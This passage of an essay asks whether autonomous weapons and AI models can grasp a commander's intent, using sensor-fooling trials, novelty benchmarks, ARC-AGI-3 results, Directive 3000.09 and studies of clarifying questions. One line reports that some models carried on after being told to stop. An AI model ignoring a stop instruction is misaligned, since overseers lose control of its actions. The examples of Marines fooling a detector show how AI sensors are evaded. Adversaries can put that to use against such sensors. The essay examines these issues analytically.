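The enemy can also present the sensors with something ordinary. Paul Scharre, whose sniper team met the girl with the goats, describes a trial in his second book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching on foot. For six days its engineers improved the system while a group of Marines walked about in front of it. They then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected from about 300 metres. The system detected none of them. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box and could be heard giggling, and one stripped the branches off a fir tree and walked along dressed as the tree.

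Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, so it is second-hand, and it concerns one day's trial of an experimental detector. It is still useful because the system had learned what a walking person looks like but not what the commander of a guard post wants to know about, which is anyone coming closer, in any posture. Any sentry would have stopped the box, and a current model that takes in both pictures and text would probably report a box moving along a road. But these Marines had spent six days in front of the system they had to beat, and people given six days with a newer model might find out what it overlooks.

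The case of the Russian bombers is harder to judge. Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres laid over the wings and bodies of long-range bombers parked at Engels air base. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect against small drones, others that they were meant to hide the aircraft's heat. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, publicly gave another explanation, that computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. That is plausible, since missiles that compare the target with a stored picture rely on its outline, which the tyres break up. But nobody seems to have published a test, and the Russian air force has not explained the tyres. When Ukrainian drones destroyed a number of bombers in June 2025, footage showed tyres on some of the aircraft. Those drones had human pilots, at least for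 much of the flight, and a person can recognise a bomber despite the tyres.

Whatever the tyres were for, the trick would work only until somebody added photographs of tyre-covered bombers to the training data. The next trick would be different, so an army cannot test resistance to disguise with a fixed set of pictures.

In the bridge case, a haystack in a field on the enemy's side stands 400 metres from the road at midnight and 360 metres from it at 0400. In the twin case, a farmer with a tractor moves it the same distance at first light. A rule that lists soldiers and vehicles does not cover haystacks. An image detector that examines one frame at a time correctly identifies the haystack each time but never reports that it has moved. An officer who noticed the difference would understand it without explanation. So would a language model, since English literature has described armies disguised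 by moving trees since *Macbeth*, but it can use that knowledge only if the unit's log records where the haystack was.

To find out which of them an enemy could fool, the army would have to give a team equal time to study the machine and the lieutenants, then have the team try to get past each. If the team got past both about equally often, that would support the claim that the machine had learned what a guard is for. If obvious disguises fooled the machine, as they fooled the DARPA detector, but not the lieutenants, that would strongly support the argument against machines.

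### A request for buses

The decisive fact may have nothing to do with the order's subject. Suppose a town lies 30 km upstream of the bridge, just below a dam. At 0230 the town's officials ask neighbouring districts for every bus they can spare, without giving a reason. Ten minutes later the grid operator reports that the dam's power station has stopped generating. If the dam has given way and the water travels at three metres a second, it will reach the bridge shortly before 0530, when the brigade will be on it.

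Neither message mentions water, the bridge or the enemy, so a rule-follower would have no reason to act on them. Even a careful officer might file them away, because towns need buses for many reasons and power stations often stop. The best officers would look at the map, see the dam, and warn the brigade that the crossing might have to finish early or wait. In the twin scenario, the town wants the buses because its railway line has closed, and the power station has stopped for repairs announced last week.

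This is the purest test of the relevance problem among the four, since the unit has no enemy to interpret and no sign to read. It also gives the learned model its best chance to outperform people. A model can process both messages as carefully at 0240 as at noon, and its training data covers the evacuation of towns below failing dams. If a model warned the brigade in the first case and stayed silent in the twin, across many such pairs, it would be hard to maintain that context can't be learned from data. If it stayed silent in both cases but named the dam when asked what the buses might be for, its failure would be the one that SaliTrap measures. A model that raised the alarm in both cases would be useless for a different reason, because the brigade would be ignoring its warnings by 0400.

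Armies do get caught like this. When the Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro broke early on 6 June 2023, the flood spread over positions on the lower bank, and a Ukrainian officer told CNN that it had caught Russian troops there. Since Kakhovka, a dam by itself is no longer unfamiliar to any model trained on recent text, so test writers have to hide the dam behind something like the buses.

### Changing the rules without notice

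In 2019 DARPA began funding systematic research on surprises through a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Research teams built programs to play Monopoly, a version of Minecraft, a copy of Angry Birds, and a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Evaluators changed a game partway through a series of rounds, for instance by making the cart heavier, without telling the program when or how. A program did well if it detected the change soon, raised few false alarms beforehand, and recovered to near its old level of play.

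One of the programs was HYDRA, which Shiwali Mohan, Wiktor Piotrowski and colleagues described in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023). HYDRA uses an explicit model of how its world works to predict what each action will do. When its predictions stop matching its observations, it searches for changes to the model that would make them match again, such as a heavier cart in a pole-balancing game. In that game it recovered in fewer rounds than neural networks trained by trial and error, including networks that kept learning after the game changed. When a plan failed in a Minecraft-like world, RAPid-Learn, a program from Shivam Goel and colleagues (2022), practised until it found a way round the obstacle, then stored the new skill. It needed less practice than networks that had to adapt what they had learned on earlier tasks.

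These results favour systems that detect when their own expectations fail, and the unit at the bridge could do the same. It could record at midnight that the head of the column should reach the crossroads by 0330, and look for an explanation if the column is late. That would catch some surprises that the unit could not recognise directly.

However, the programs had help. HYDRA's designers chose which quantities it could adjust, so it could repair only the kinds of change they had provided for, much as the author of an order can provide only for the exceptions she thinks of. The games also kept their goals when their rules changed, and a program could lose a few rounds while it adapted, but the unit has one night, and part of what it must work out is what its commander wants. The programs also predate today's language models, so their scores are weak evidence of how those models would do.

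### ARC-AGI-3

A more recent benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), withholds the goal as well. It presents small turn-based games without instructions, and the player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. The designers left out language and outside knowledge so that nobody could succeed by having read a lot. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%.

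The score depends on how efficiently a player learns as well as on how far it gets. According to *Schema* (2026), which tests a system on the public games, level 1 of a game is worth one point, level 2 two points, and so on. A player earns a level's points multiplied by (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a person typically needed the first time and a is the number the player used. The multiplier cannot exceed 1.15, and a player's total cannot exceed the points for the levels it finished. A game with five levels is worth 15 points, so a player who finishes the first three in as many actions as a person gets 6/15, or 40%. A player who takes twice as many actions on each of those levels gets a quarter of that, or 10%.

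ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 on the Standard harness, which uses the same plain software connection for every company's model. This is the figure to use when comparing models. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long session. Newer models have since passed 97% on ARC Prize's running list of results, but the list doesn't show which harness each figure comes from. Its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, so the high scores are probably not comparable with 62.7%.

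| System | Date in 2026 | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI systems | March | Below 1% | Launch of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | Not stated in the list |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | OpenAI's own session features |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% | Not stated in the list |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% | Not stated in the list |
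| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% | Not stated in the list |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00% | Not stated in the list |

The difference between Astra's two scores bears on the relevance problem. On the Standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. On the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning from one request to the next. On the same games, its score was lower by more than a third of the possible total when it had to decide for itself what would matter later. Some of that difference may have other causes, but the unit at the bridge has only its log, which is closer to the Standard condition.

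With OpenAI's features, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize took its human figures from about 500 members of the public and, for each level, counted only those who finished it. A person picked at random would therefore probably score below 100%, even though people as a group can solve every level.

These scores count against a claim that often accompanies the fifth premise, that a machine is helpless outside its training data, because the models learned games that were new to them. But the benchmark excludes background knowledge, so it cannot show that a model has absorbed any. Players can also explore and try things, while the unit cannot blow up the bridge to see what happens. ARC Prize itself points out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

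The unit may also have no access to a data centre. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where a system must run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours and use only openly available models. The competition uses different hidden games, so this score is not exactly comparable with the others. It is still a better guide than the 62.7% to what a vehicle could do under jamming, though an army could put more than one processor in the vehicle.

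### Seven types of order

*Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sorts what soldiers might mean by a robot that understands intent into seven types, roughly by how much the robot must interpret and how much it must already know. The seven types follow, with examples from the bridge.

| Type | What the robot must do | At the bridge |
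|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | Carry out a stated action, choosing its own path | "Drive to the bridge" |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | Work out which object or place the speaker means | "Park behind the barn" |
| 3. Performance condition | Apply an abstract condition | "Get there unseen" |
| 4. Determine tasking | Turn a goal into particular actions | "Make sure the brigade can cross" |
| 5. Adaptation | Notice that the situation has changed, and change the task | The brigade has gone to the ford |
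| 6. Several people | Weigh instructions and information from different people | The engineers and the brigade staff want different things |
| 7. No regular human input | Choose its own tasks over a long period | The radio is dead until morning |

Holder argues that only type 4 and above test a grasp of intent, because in the earlier types the robot is told what to do and has some freedom in how to do it. This distinction is useful for checking claims that a system "understands commander's intent", because many demonstrations show a robot going to the right car when a soldier points at it, which is type 2.

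All four variants of the bridge order belong to type 5, which includes breaking off to do something more urgent that nobody assigned, and recognising that the whole plan has failed, for example because the force is far larger than expected or the hostages are not where the plan put them. The request for buses requires the unit to recognise that the plan has failed, since it would have to tell the brigade that its crossing was in danger. If the radio is dead, the variants also belong to type 7. Holder did not expect robots to have permission to use lethal force, and wrote that the reasoning required would increase greatly if they did. The bridge unit is armed, so its task is harder than anything on his list.

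### A test with lieutenants

Shattuck's method needs only a few additions to compare machines with officers. Battalion commanders would write an order with a statement of intent, as they did in his study. Lieutenants and machines would then get the same order, maps, doctrine and stream of reports, which would include one of the unfamiliar events.

Before the commander sees any response, she writes down what she would want done, what else she would accept, and what she would never want. Shattuck's commanders said only what they expected, which led to Stewart's objection. The commander should also judge without knowing which answers came from machines, so someone has to put them all into the same format.

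Each unfamiliar case is paired with a familiar one, like that of the fuel trucks that are too heavy for the bridge. A subject gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right. If each case comes down to staying or leaving, a machine that always stays gets half the single cases right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses gets about a quarter of the pairs.

The cases are new, written after the model's training has ended and not published. The model runs on a closed network so that its developer doesn't receive them. The cases for the disguises come from people who have had time to study both the machine and the lieutenants.

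Three of Shattuck's 17 matches were right by accident, so an observer has to find out why a subject acted as they did. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, describe a training card for company commanders that would help. The commander makes up a scenario, changes it with a "what if", and asks the subordinate for both an answer and the reasoning behind it. The researchers noticed that many commanders asked one "what if" after another without discussing why an answer did or did not fit their intent, so the card makes them take one at a time.

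The explanations that people and models give for their decisions aren't always accurate. A safer check is to remove the facts the subject cited. If the unit says it warned the brigade because of the buses and the power station, it should not give the warning when both messages are missing.

Each machine would also answer the unfamiliar cases as plain questions, given only the relevant reports. If it does well on these but badly in the full stream of reports, it had the knowledge but did not use it. "Ask the commander" needs its own answer category, because a unit with a working radio would often be right to give that answer.

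The same setup could test two ways of making orders easier to interpret. Holder describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues (2007) in which teams whose intent statements set out priorities, such as how much risk to accept, agreed better about the intent and adapted better than teams whose statements prescribed particular courses of action. Half the orders in the test could list priorities, to see whether this helps machines as much. Orvis and colleagues found that shared understanding of the commander's intent rose after 166 soldiers in 49 teams used their card for two hours. Before the test, lieutenants could spend two hours on "what ifs" with the commander, and the machine could have the transcript. If the transcript helped the machine about as much as the session helped the lieutenants, local background would be less of an obstacle than it seems.

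### How many cases

Shattuck's commanders accepted 53% of their subordinates' answers. If a machine satisfied them 75% of the time, a test would need about 74 independent episodes for the machine and 74 for the officers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive. Shattuck had 32 episodes in all. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 53% against 63%, would take about 380 episodes in each group.

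Episodes that share a commander are not independent, because a strict commander judges all of them strictly. If each commander judges a group of eight answers and the correlation between those judgments is 0.1, the test needs 1.7 times as many episodes, or 126 instead of 74. That takes 16 commanders, four times as many as Shattuck had. Drawing a separate conclusion about each of the four kinds of event would require 126 episodes of each kind. Running the machine a thousand times on the same case shows how consistent it is but does not add cases.

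The most important comparison for the fifth premise is between how much officers' scores and the machine's scores drop from familiar cases to their unfamiliar twins. Officers will presumably do worse on the unfamiliar cases. If the machine has absorbed what officers rely on, its score should drop by about as much as theirs. If it has learned only the usual responses, it should do well on the familiar cases and drop much more on the unfamiliar ones. Comparing two drops takes roughly twice as many episodes in each condition as comparing two scores, unless results on the paired cases are closely related.

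The machine could lose more accuracy than the officers on unfamiliar cases and still score higher. If the officers fell from 70% on the twins to 53% on the unfamiliar cases, and the machine from 95% to 60%, the machine would have lost 35 points against the officers' 17. Critics would be right that it depends more on having seen the situation before, yet it would still have done what the commander wanted more often than the officers did on both kinds of case. A commander choosing between them would want to know what the machine did in the 40% of unfamiliar cases it got wrong. Staying an hour too long at an empty bridge and firing on seated men would each count as one mistake, so the test should record what the consequences of each mistake would have been.

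## Asking, stopping and narrowing the task

Armies are unlikely to wait for a test with hundreds of episodes before they field uncrewed weapons, and one practical reply to the argument against machines is that armies do not have to wait. On this view, a machine does not need to grasp the commander's whole intent if it asks when it is unsure, stops when it cannot continue as instructed, and is given only tasks that need little context. For instance, the bridge unit could radio its commander at 0555 and ask whether to leave.

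### Directive 3000.09

Part of this reply is US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers both weapons that select and attack targets on their own and those that attack targets a person has chosen. Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that such a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, area and any other relevant limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

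An engagement is a use of force against a target, so the rule would apply if the bridge unit chased a tank out of its sector or kept shooting after the period its commander intended. It would not apply if the unit drove off at 0600 while the brigade was still on the road, because driving off is not an engagement. It might not protect the enemy soldiers who lay down their rifles and sit in the road, because they are inside the area at the right time. The directive separately requires operators to follow the law of war, but a person or a machine still has to recognise the surrender.

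Officers sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that a human had to authorise the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls him "simply wrong". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon asks for human input when it cannot keep within its limits.

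The wording has changed once. In 2012 the Department of Defense set only a time limit, and a weapon that could not keep to it had to stop or "seek additional human operator input". The 2023 version added limits of area and circumstance. It also replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre, in comments published by the think tank CNAS (2023), calls a softer requirement. The change from "seek" to "obtain" seems to have attracted less notice, but it matters when the radio is jammed. A weapon that has called three times without a reply has sought input but not obtained it, so under the newer wording it must stop.

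The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which puts the deadline at 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discussed what it should contain. No new text appears to be public.

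Other doctrine may be moving away from asking. The Pentagon revised its principles for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A machine that has to ask will stop if nobody answers, whereas one that humans only monitor will presumably carry on until somebody objects.

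### Noticing that there is something to ask

A unit can check its clock and position without understanding its order. To ask about anything else, it must first notice that the order no longer fits, which is a judgment of relevance. If the unit treats the three messages about the ford as routine, it will have no reason to ask the commander about the order.

Engineers might program the unit to ask whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. This catches uncertainty about what an object is, but not about what it means for the order. If the detector correctly classifies the five men sitting in the road as enemy soldiers and its confidence is high, the unit would never ask.

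Still, asking takes less understanding than deciding. To warn the brigade about the dam, the unit must work out why a town wants buses and how long the water will take to reach the bridge. It can ask as soon as it suspects that the buses and a stopped power station upstream might matter, and the commander or her staff can work out the rest. So the objection is right that asking cannot replace judgments of relevance, but those judgments can be much rougher.

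Rough judgments produce a lot of questions. Suppose that three of the night's hundred reports matter, and that the unit asks about 90% of the reports that matter and 10% of those that don't. It will ask about twelve questions between midnight and 0500, fewer than three of them worth asking. A commander with twelve such units would get a question every two minutes. If the units asked about only 2% of the irrelevant reports, she would still get one every five or six minutes while running a battle.

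The commander can avoid some of this by deciding in advance when the unit must wait for her. An order that ends "and do not leave until I release you" covers the case of the late brigade even if the unit understands nothing about columns or transporters. This helps only with decisions she foresees, and only while the radio works.

### Do language models ask?

Several studies from 2025 measured how often language models ask when they lack information. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, compared logs of people using chat assistants with logs of people helping one another. The models were a third as likely as the human helpers to ask for clarification, and a sixteenth as likely to follow up with a request of their own. Some of the human conversations were about booking trips, where the helper has to ask questions to do the job, so the comparison probably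 makes the models look somewhat worse than they are.

Choosing the right question is a separate skill. Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang built *QuestBench* from problems in logic, planning and school arithmetic, each missing one fact needed to solve it. Models had to choose which question to ask from a list. They did well on the arithmetic but picked the right question only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning, and sometimes chose wrongly even on problems they could solve when nothing was missing. The bridge unit would have a harder job, since nobody gives it a list or tells it that exactly one fact is missing.

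Orders and reports also arrive in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations, giving models the same instructions either all at once or over several messages. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models often guessed at what was missing, answered early, and then relied too heavily on that answer when later messages contradicted the guess. A unit that decides at 0100 that the brigade is coming by the bridge could likewise hold to that decision despite the messages about the ford.

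Asking helps when models do it. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave models vague descriptions of software faults and a simulated user who knew the details. The models were poor at telling a vague description from a complete one, but they fixed considerably more faults when they questioned the user.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably ask better questions. None of the studies used military orders. Their results agree fairly well with the later SaliTrap results, in which some models noticed a problem and carried on, even after being told to stop. Rating answers differently in training could change this behaviour, but a model rewarded for asking may start asking about everything.

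### When nobody answers

The unexpected events that make a unit need to ask its commander a question often cut off communication as well. An enemy who wants to take the bridge will probably jam the unit's radio just before he attacks. The 2012 directive listed degraded communications, jamming and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure, according to *weapons autonomy*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. In a student monograph, *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), US Air Force major Curtis Michael observes that it becomes less clear what "appropriate" human control would be when adversaries set out to disrupt communications. He also argues that mission command is a good guide to using such weapons.

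The directive calls for stopping. This is usually the cautious choice for a missile heading for a target, because at worst the target is left standing. The bridge unit has no equally harmless option. Its commander could choose among several defaults for a night without a radio, but each fails in some circumstances.

| Default when nobody answers | Brigade two hours late | Brigade has gone to the ford | Enemy tanks attack the bridge | Enemy soldiers sit down in the road |
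|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop firing and stay | Works if nobody attacks | Waits for nobody | Loses the bridge | Spares them |
| Withdraw | Leaves the bridge unguarded | Works | Loses the bridge | Spares them |
| Follow the letter of the order | Leaves too early | Holds for nothing until 0600 | Holds until 0600 | May shoot them |
| Hold and fire until relieved | Works | Holds for nothing, and for longer | Holds | May shoot them |

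A mixture does better than any of these. The unit could stay until relieved and fire only at armoured vehicles that attack the bridge. This works if the brigade is late or tanks attack, and it spares the men in the road. If the brigade has gone elsewhere, the commander loses little more than time and some vehicles. But enemy infantry would soon learn that they could walk up and take the bridge. The commander has to decide beforehand which mistake would do the least harm. The default then reflects a little of her intent, but only for the situations she anticipated.

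### A ship and a town

The mixed default works as well as it does because it narrows the unit's targets to vehicles, which are easier to judge than people. Armies can also narrow a weapon's task by area and by time. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, holds that it makes no sense to call a weapon reliable without saying for what task and in whose hands. Its example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view. The missile does this very predictably, so if someone launches it where civilian transmitters are working, it will predictably hit one. The article blames the person who launched it there. On this account, the missile doesn't need to grasp intent because the person who chooses the place and time supplies it, which works as long as little changes before the missile arrives.

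Ships are among the clearest candidates for narrow weapons because there is little time to ask an officer. A missile flying low at 300 metres a second reaches a ship about 83 seconds after the ship's radar first detects it at 25 km. If an officer takes 30 seconds to answer a question, the missile covers 9 km before the answer comes. Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire only at objects and an operator supervises them.

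| | Ship's defence against missiles | Armed patrol in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A few kilometres of air and sea around the ship | A few streets |
| Time | While the threat lasts | Two hours |
| Type of target | Fast objects heading for the ship | Armed people who threaten the patrol |
| Unstated knowledge still needed | Which friendly aircraft may return damaged and silent, and who is in the line of fire | Who carries a gun for ordinary reasons, what gestures mean here, what a crowd has gathered for |

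Even an automatic gun on a ship needs some context. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile flew towards a group of American ships, and the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. An automatic gun on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*. The *Jarrett*'s crew knew the battleship was behind the cloud, but the gun did not take that into account. A rule about which directions are safe would have prevented this. A ship at sea needs fairly few such rules, but a ship near an airport or in harbour needs many more.

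The patrol covers a smaller area for a shorter time than many ships do, but this barely helps. A man with a rifle may be a policeman or a shopkeeper guarding his stock. The girl with the goats would have been inside any boundary Scharre's team could have drawn on a map. Limiting the patrol's targets to people who are shooting excludes the girl but still includes a shopkeeper firing at looters. Patrols also have purposes that no list of targets expresses, such as reassuring residents.

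Narrowing a task works when the limits a person can write down separate the cases that matter. Speed and course separate missiles from nearly everything else around a warship, but no street, hour or kind of weapon separates the enemy from everybody else in a town. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said that people must be confident a weapon will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A boundary on a map can meet that condition if "where" refers to a place, but it does much less if "where" refers to the people being attacked.

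*Reliability Standards* also proposes an intermediate case, a machine that clears an enemy trench within a fixed area and a short period. Artillery crews may shell a purely military trench without making new judgments between shells, and the article suggests that a drone may arguably do the same. But Ruslan Anitin was in such a trench near Bakhmut when he pleaded with the drone above him. Unlike a shell in flight, a drone with a camera can respond to a surrender, so narrowing the task this way means ignoring surrenders that the machine could have been built to notice.

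At the bridge, the commander could assign the approach road and its vehicles to the machines, and the refugees, the engineers and the decision to a human platoon. Many officers would probably do this. It is a sensible use of machines, but a commander who chooses it accepts most of the argument against trusting them with intent.

### Proposals from military writers

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* names understanding and trust as the obstacles to using AI under mission command. Its first requirement for understanding is that the machine interpret the superior commander's intent, without which the whole system would suffer a "total breakdown". The machine must also explain its own intent to others, and do both fast enough to keep up with events. The last two requirements apply directly to asking, because a muddled or late question is little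 use. The article is undated and cites nothing later than 2021, and its benchmark is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute chats in which it played an assigned character. Machines can therefore pass that kind of test, but passing it is little evidence of how they would act in an operation.

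Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, similarly write in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) that today's systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent". They conclude that people must be able to step in at every level and must evaluate targets before an attack. They concede that this causes delay, but argue that the delay allows better judgment. Their statement about intent is a version of the fifth premise, that machines learn too little of what people leave unsaid. They support it with two book chapters from 2020, which cannot have tested the language models in use by 2025. The statement may still be true, but testing it would require the kind of comparison with officers that nobody has yet run.

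In May 2026 the same two writers changed their emphasis in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, calling the usual safeguard, human approval of each strike, "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a machine requests approval, its software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person can choose only from the remaining options. This is a good objection to relying on a request for approval at the end. If the unit has parked where it can only shoot or be overrun, asking for permission to shoot leaves the commander little choice.

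Their remedy is to translate the commander's intent in advance into constraints and weights that act on everything the machine does. They describe behaviour as a spectrum, like the bass and treble in music. The slow part holds lasting things such as intent and policy, the fast part holds reactions to local events, and a weighting function turns each part up or down according to risk and circumstances. They report no test of this approach.

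The second premise, that no specification can list what a subordinate needs to know, is a problem for this scheme. News that the brigade has gone to the ford and news that a lorry has stalled on the far bank are both fast and local, but the first should overturn the slow part of the order and the second should change nothing. Raising or lowering the weight on fast reactions changes the response to both reports alike, unless something else has already distinguished them.

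Weights on goals can lead to the wrong choice even in a foreseen case. Suppose that keeping the enemy off a bridge is worth 5 points and keeping it usable is worth 3. The unit can fight, with a 60% chance of achieving both goals and otherwise neither, or blow up the bridge and be certain of the first. Fighting scores 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and demolition scores 5, so the unit destroys the bridge. But if the commander needs the brigade across tonight, the two goals are worth something only together. A formula that multiplies their values would fix this example, and Annett and Giordano don't commit themselves to adding points, but someone would still have to anticipate the next case that the formula gets wrong.

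The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* argues that armies already have the rules they need. Air defence crews work under one of three settings. *Weapons hold* permits fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, *weapons tight* only at targets positively identified as hostile, and *weapons free* at anything not positively identified as friendly. A commander would set an autonomous weapon to free or tight in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, and to hold in downtown Tehran. Whoever chose the setting would be responsible for the consequences. This addresses Pigeau and McCann's worry about unaccountable power better than the other proposals do, because a specific officer chooses a named setting.

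The settings govern when to shoot, so they do not help a unit decide whether to leave the bridge. They also depend on somebody noticing that circumstances have changed. Tight suits the approach road at midnight but may be wrong once the refugees arrive at 0300. The men sitting in the road are positively identified as enemy soldiers, so a literal reading of tight would allow the unit to fire at them. Hold would protect them, but the unit would again need a working radio, and the exception for self-defence is hard to interpret for a vehicle with nobody inside. The Taiwan Strait may also be less simple than the article suggests. In 1988, during a skirmish in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

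Michael would rather begin with trust, which he places at the centre of mission command. He cites a survey in which soldiers who direct air strikes thought drones riskier than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more willing to use them. An army could treat a machine as Horn recommends treating inexperienced subordinates, with plain instructions at first and more freedom as its record improves. But unlike a lieutenant's, a machine's behaviour can change overnight with an update, so it might have to earn that freedom again. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this by requiring a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms, its surroundings or the enemy's likely countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved.
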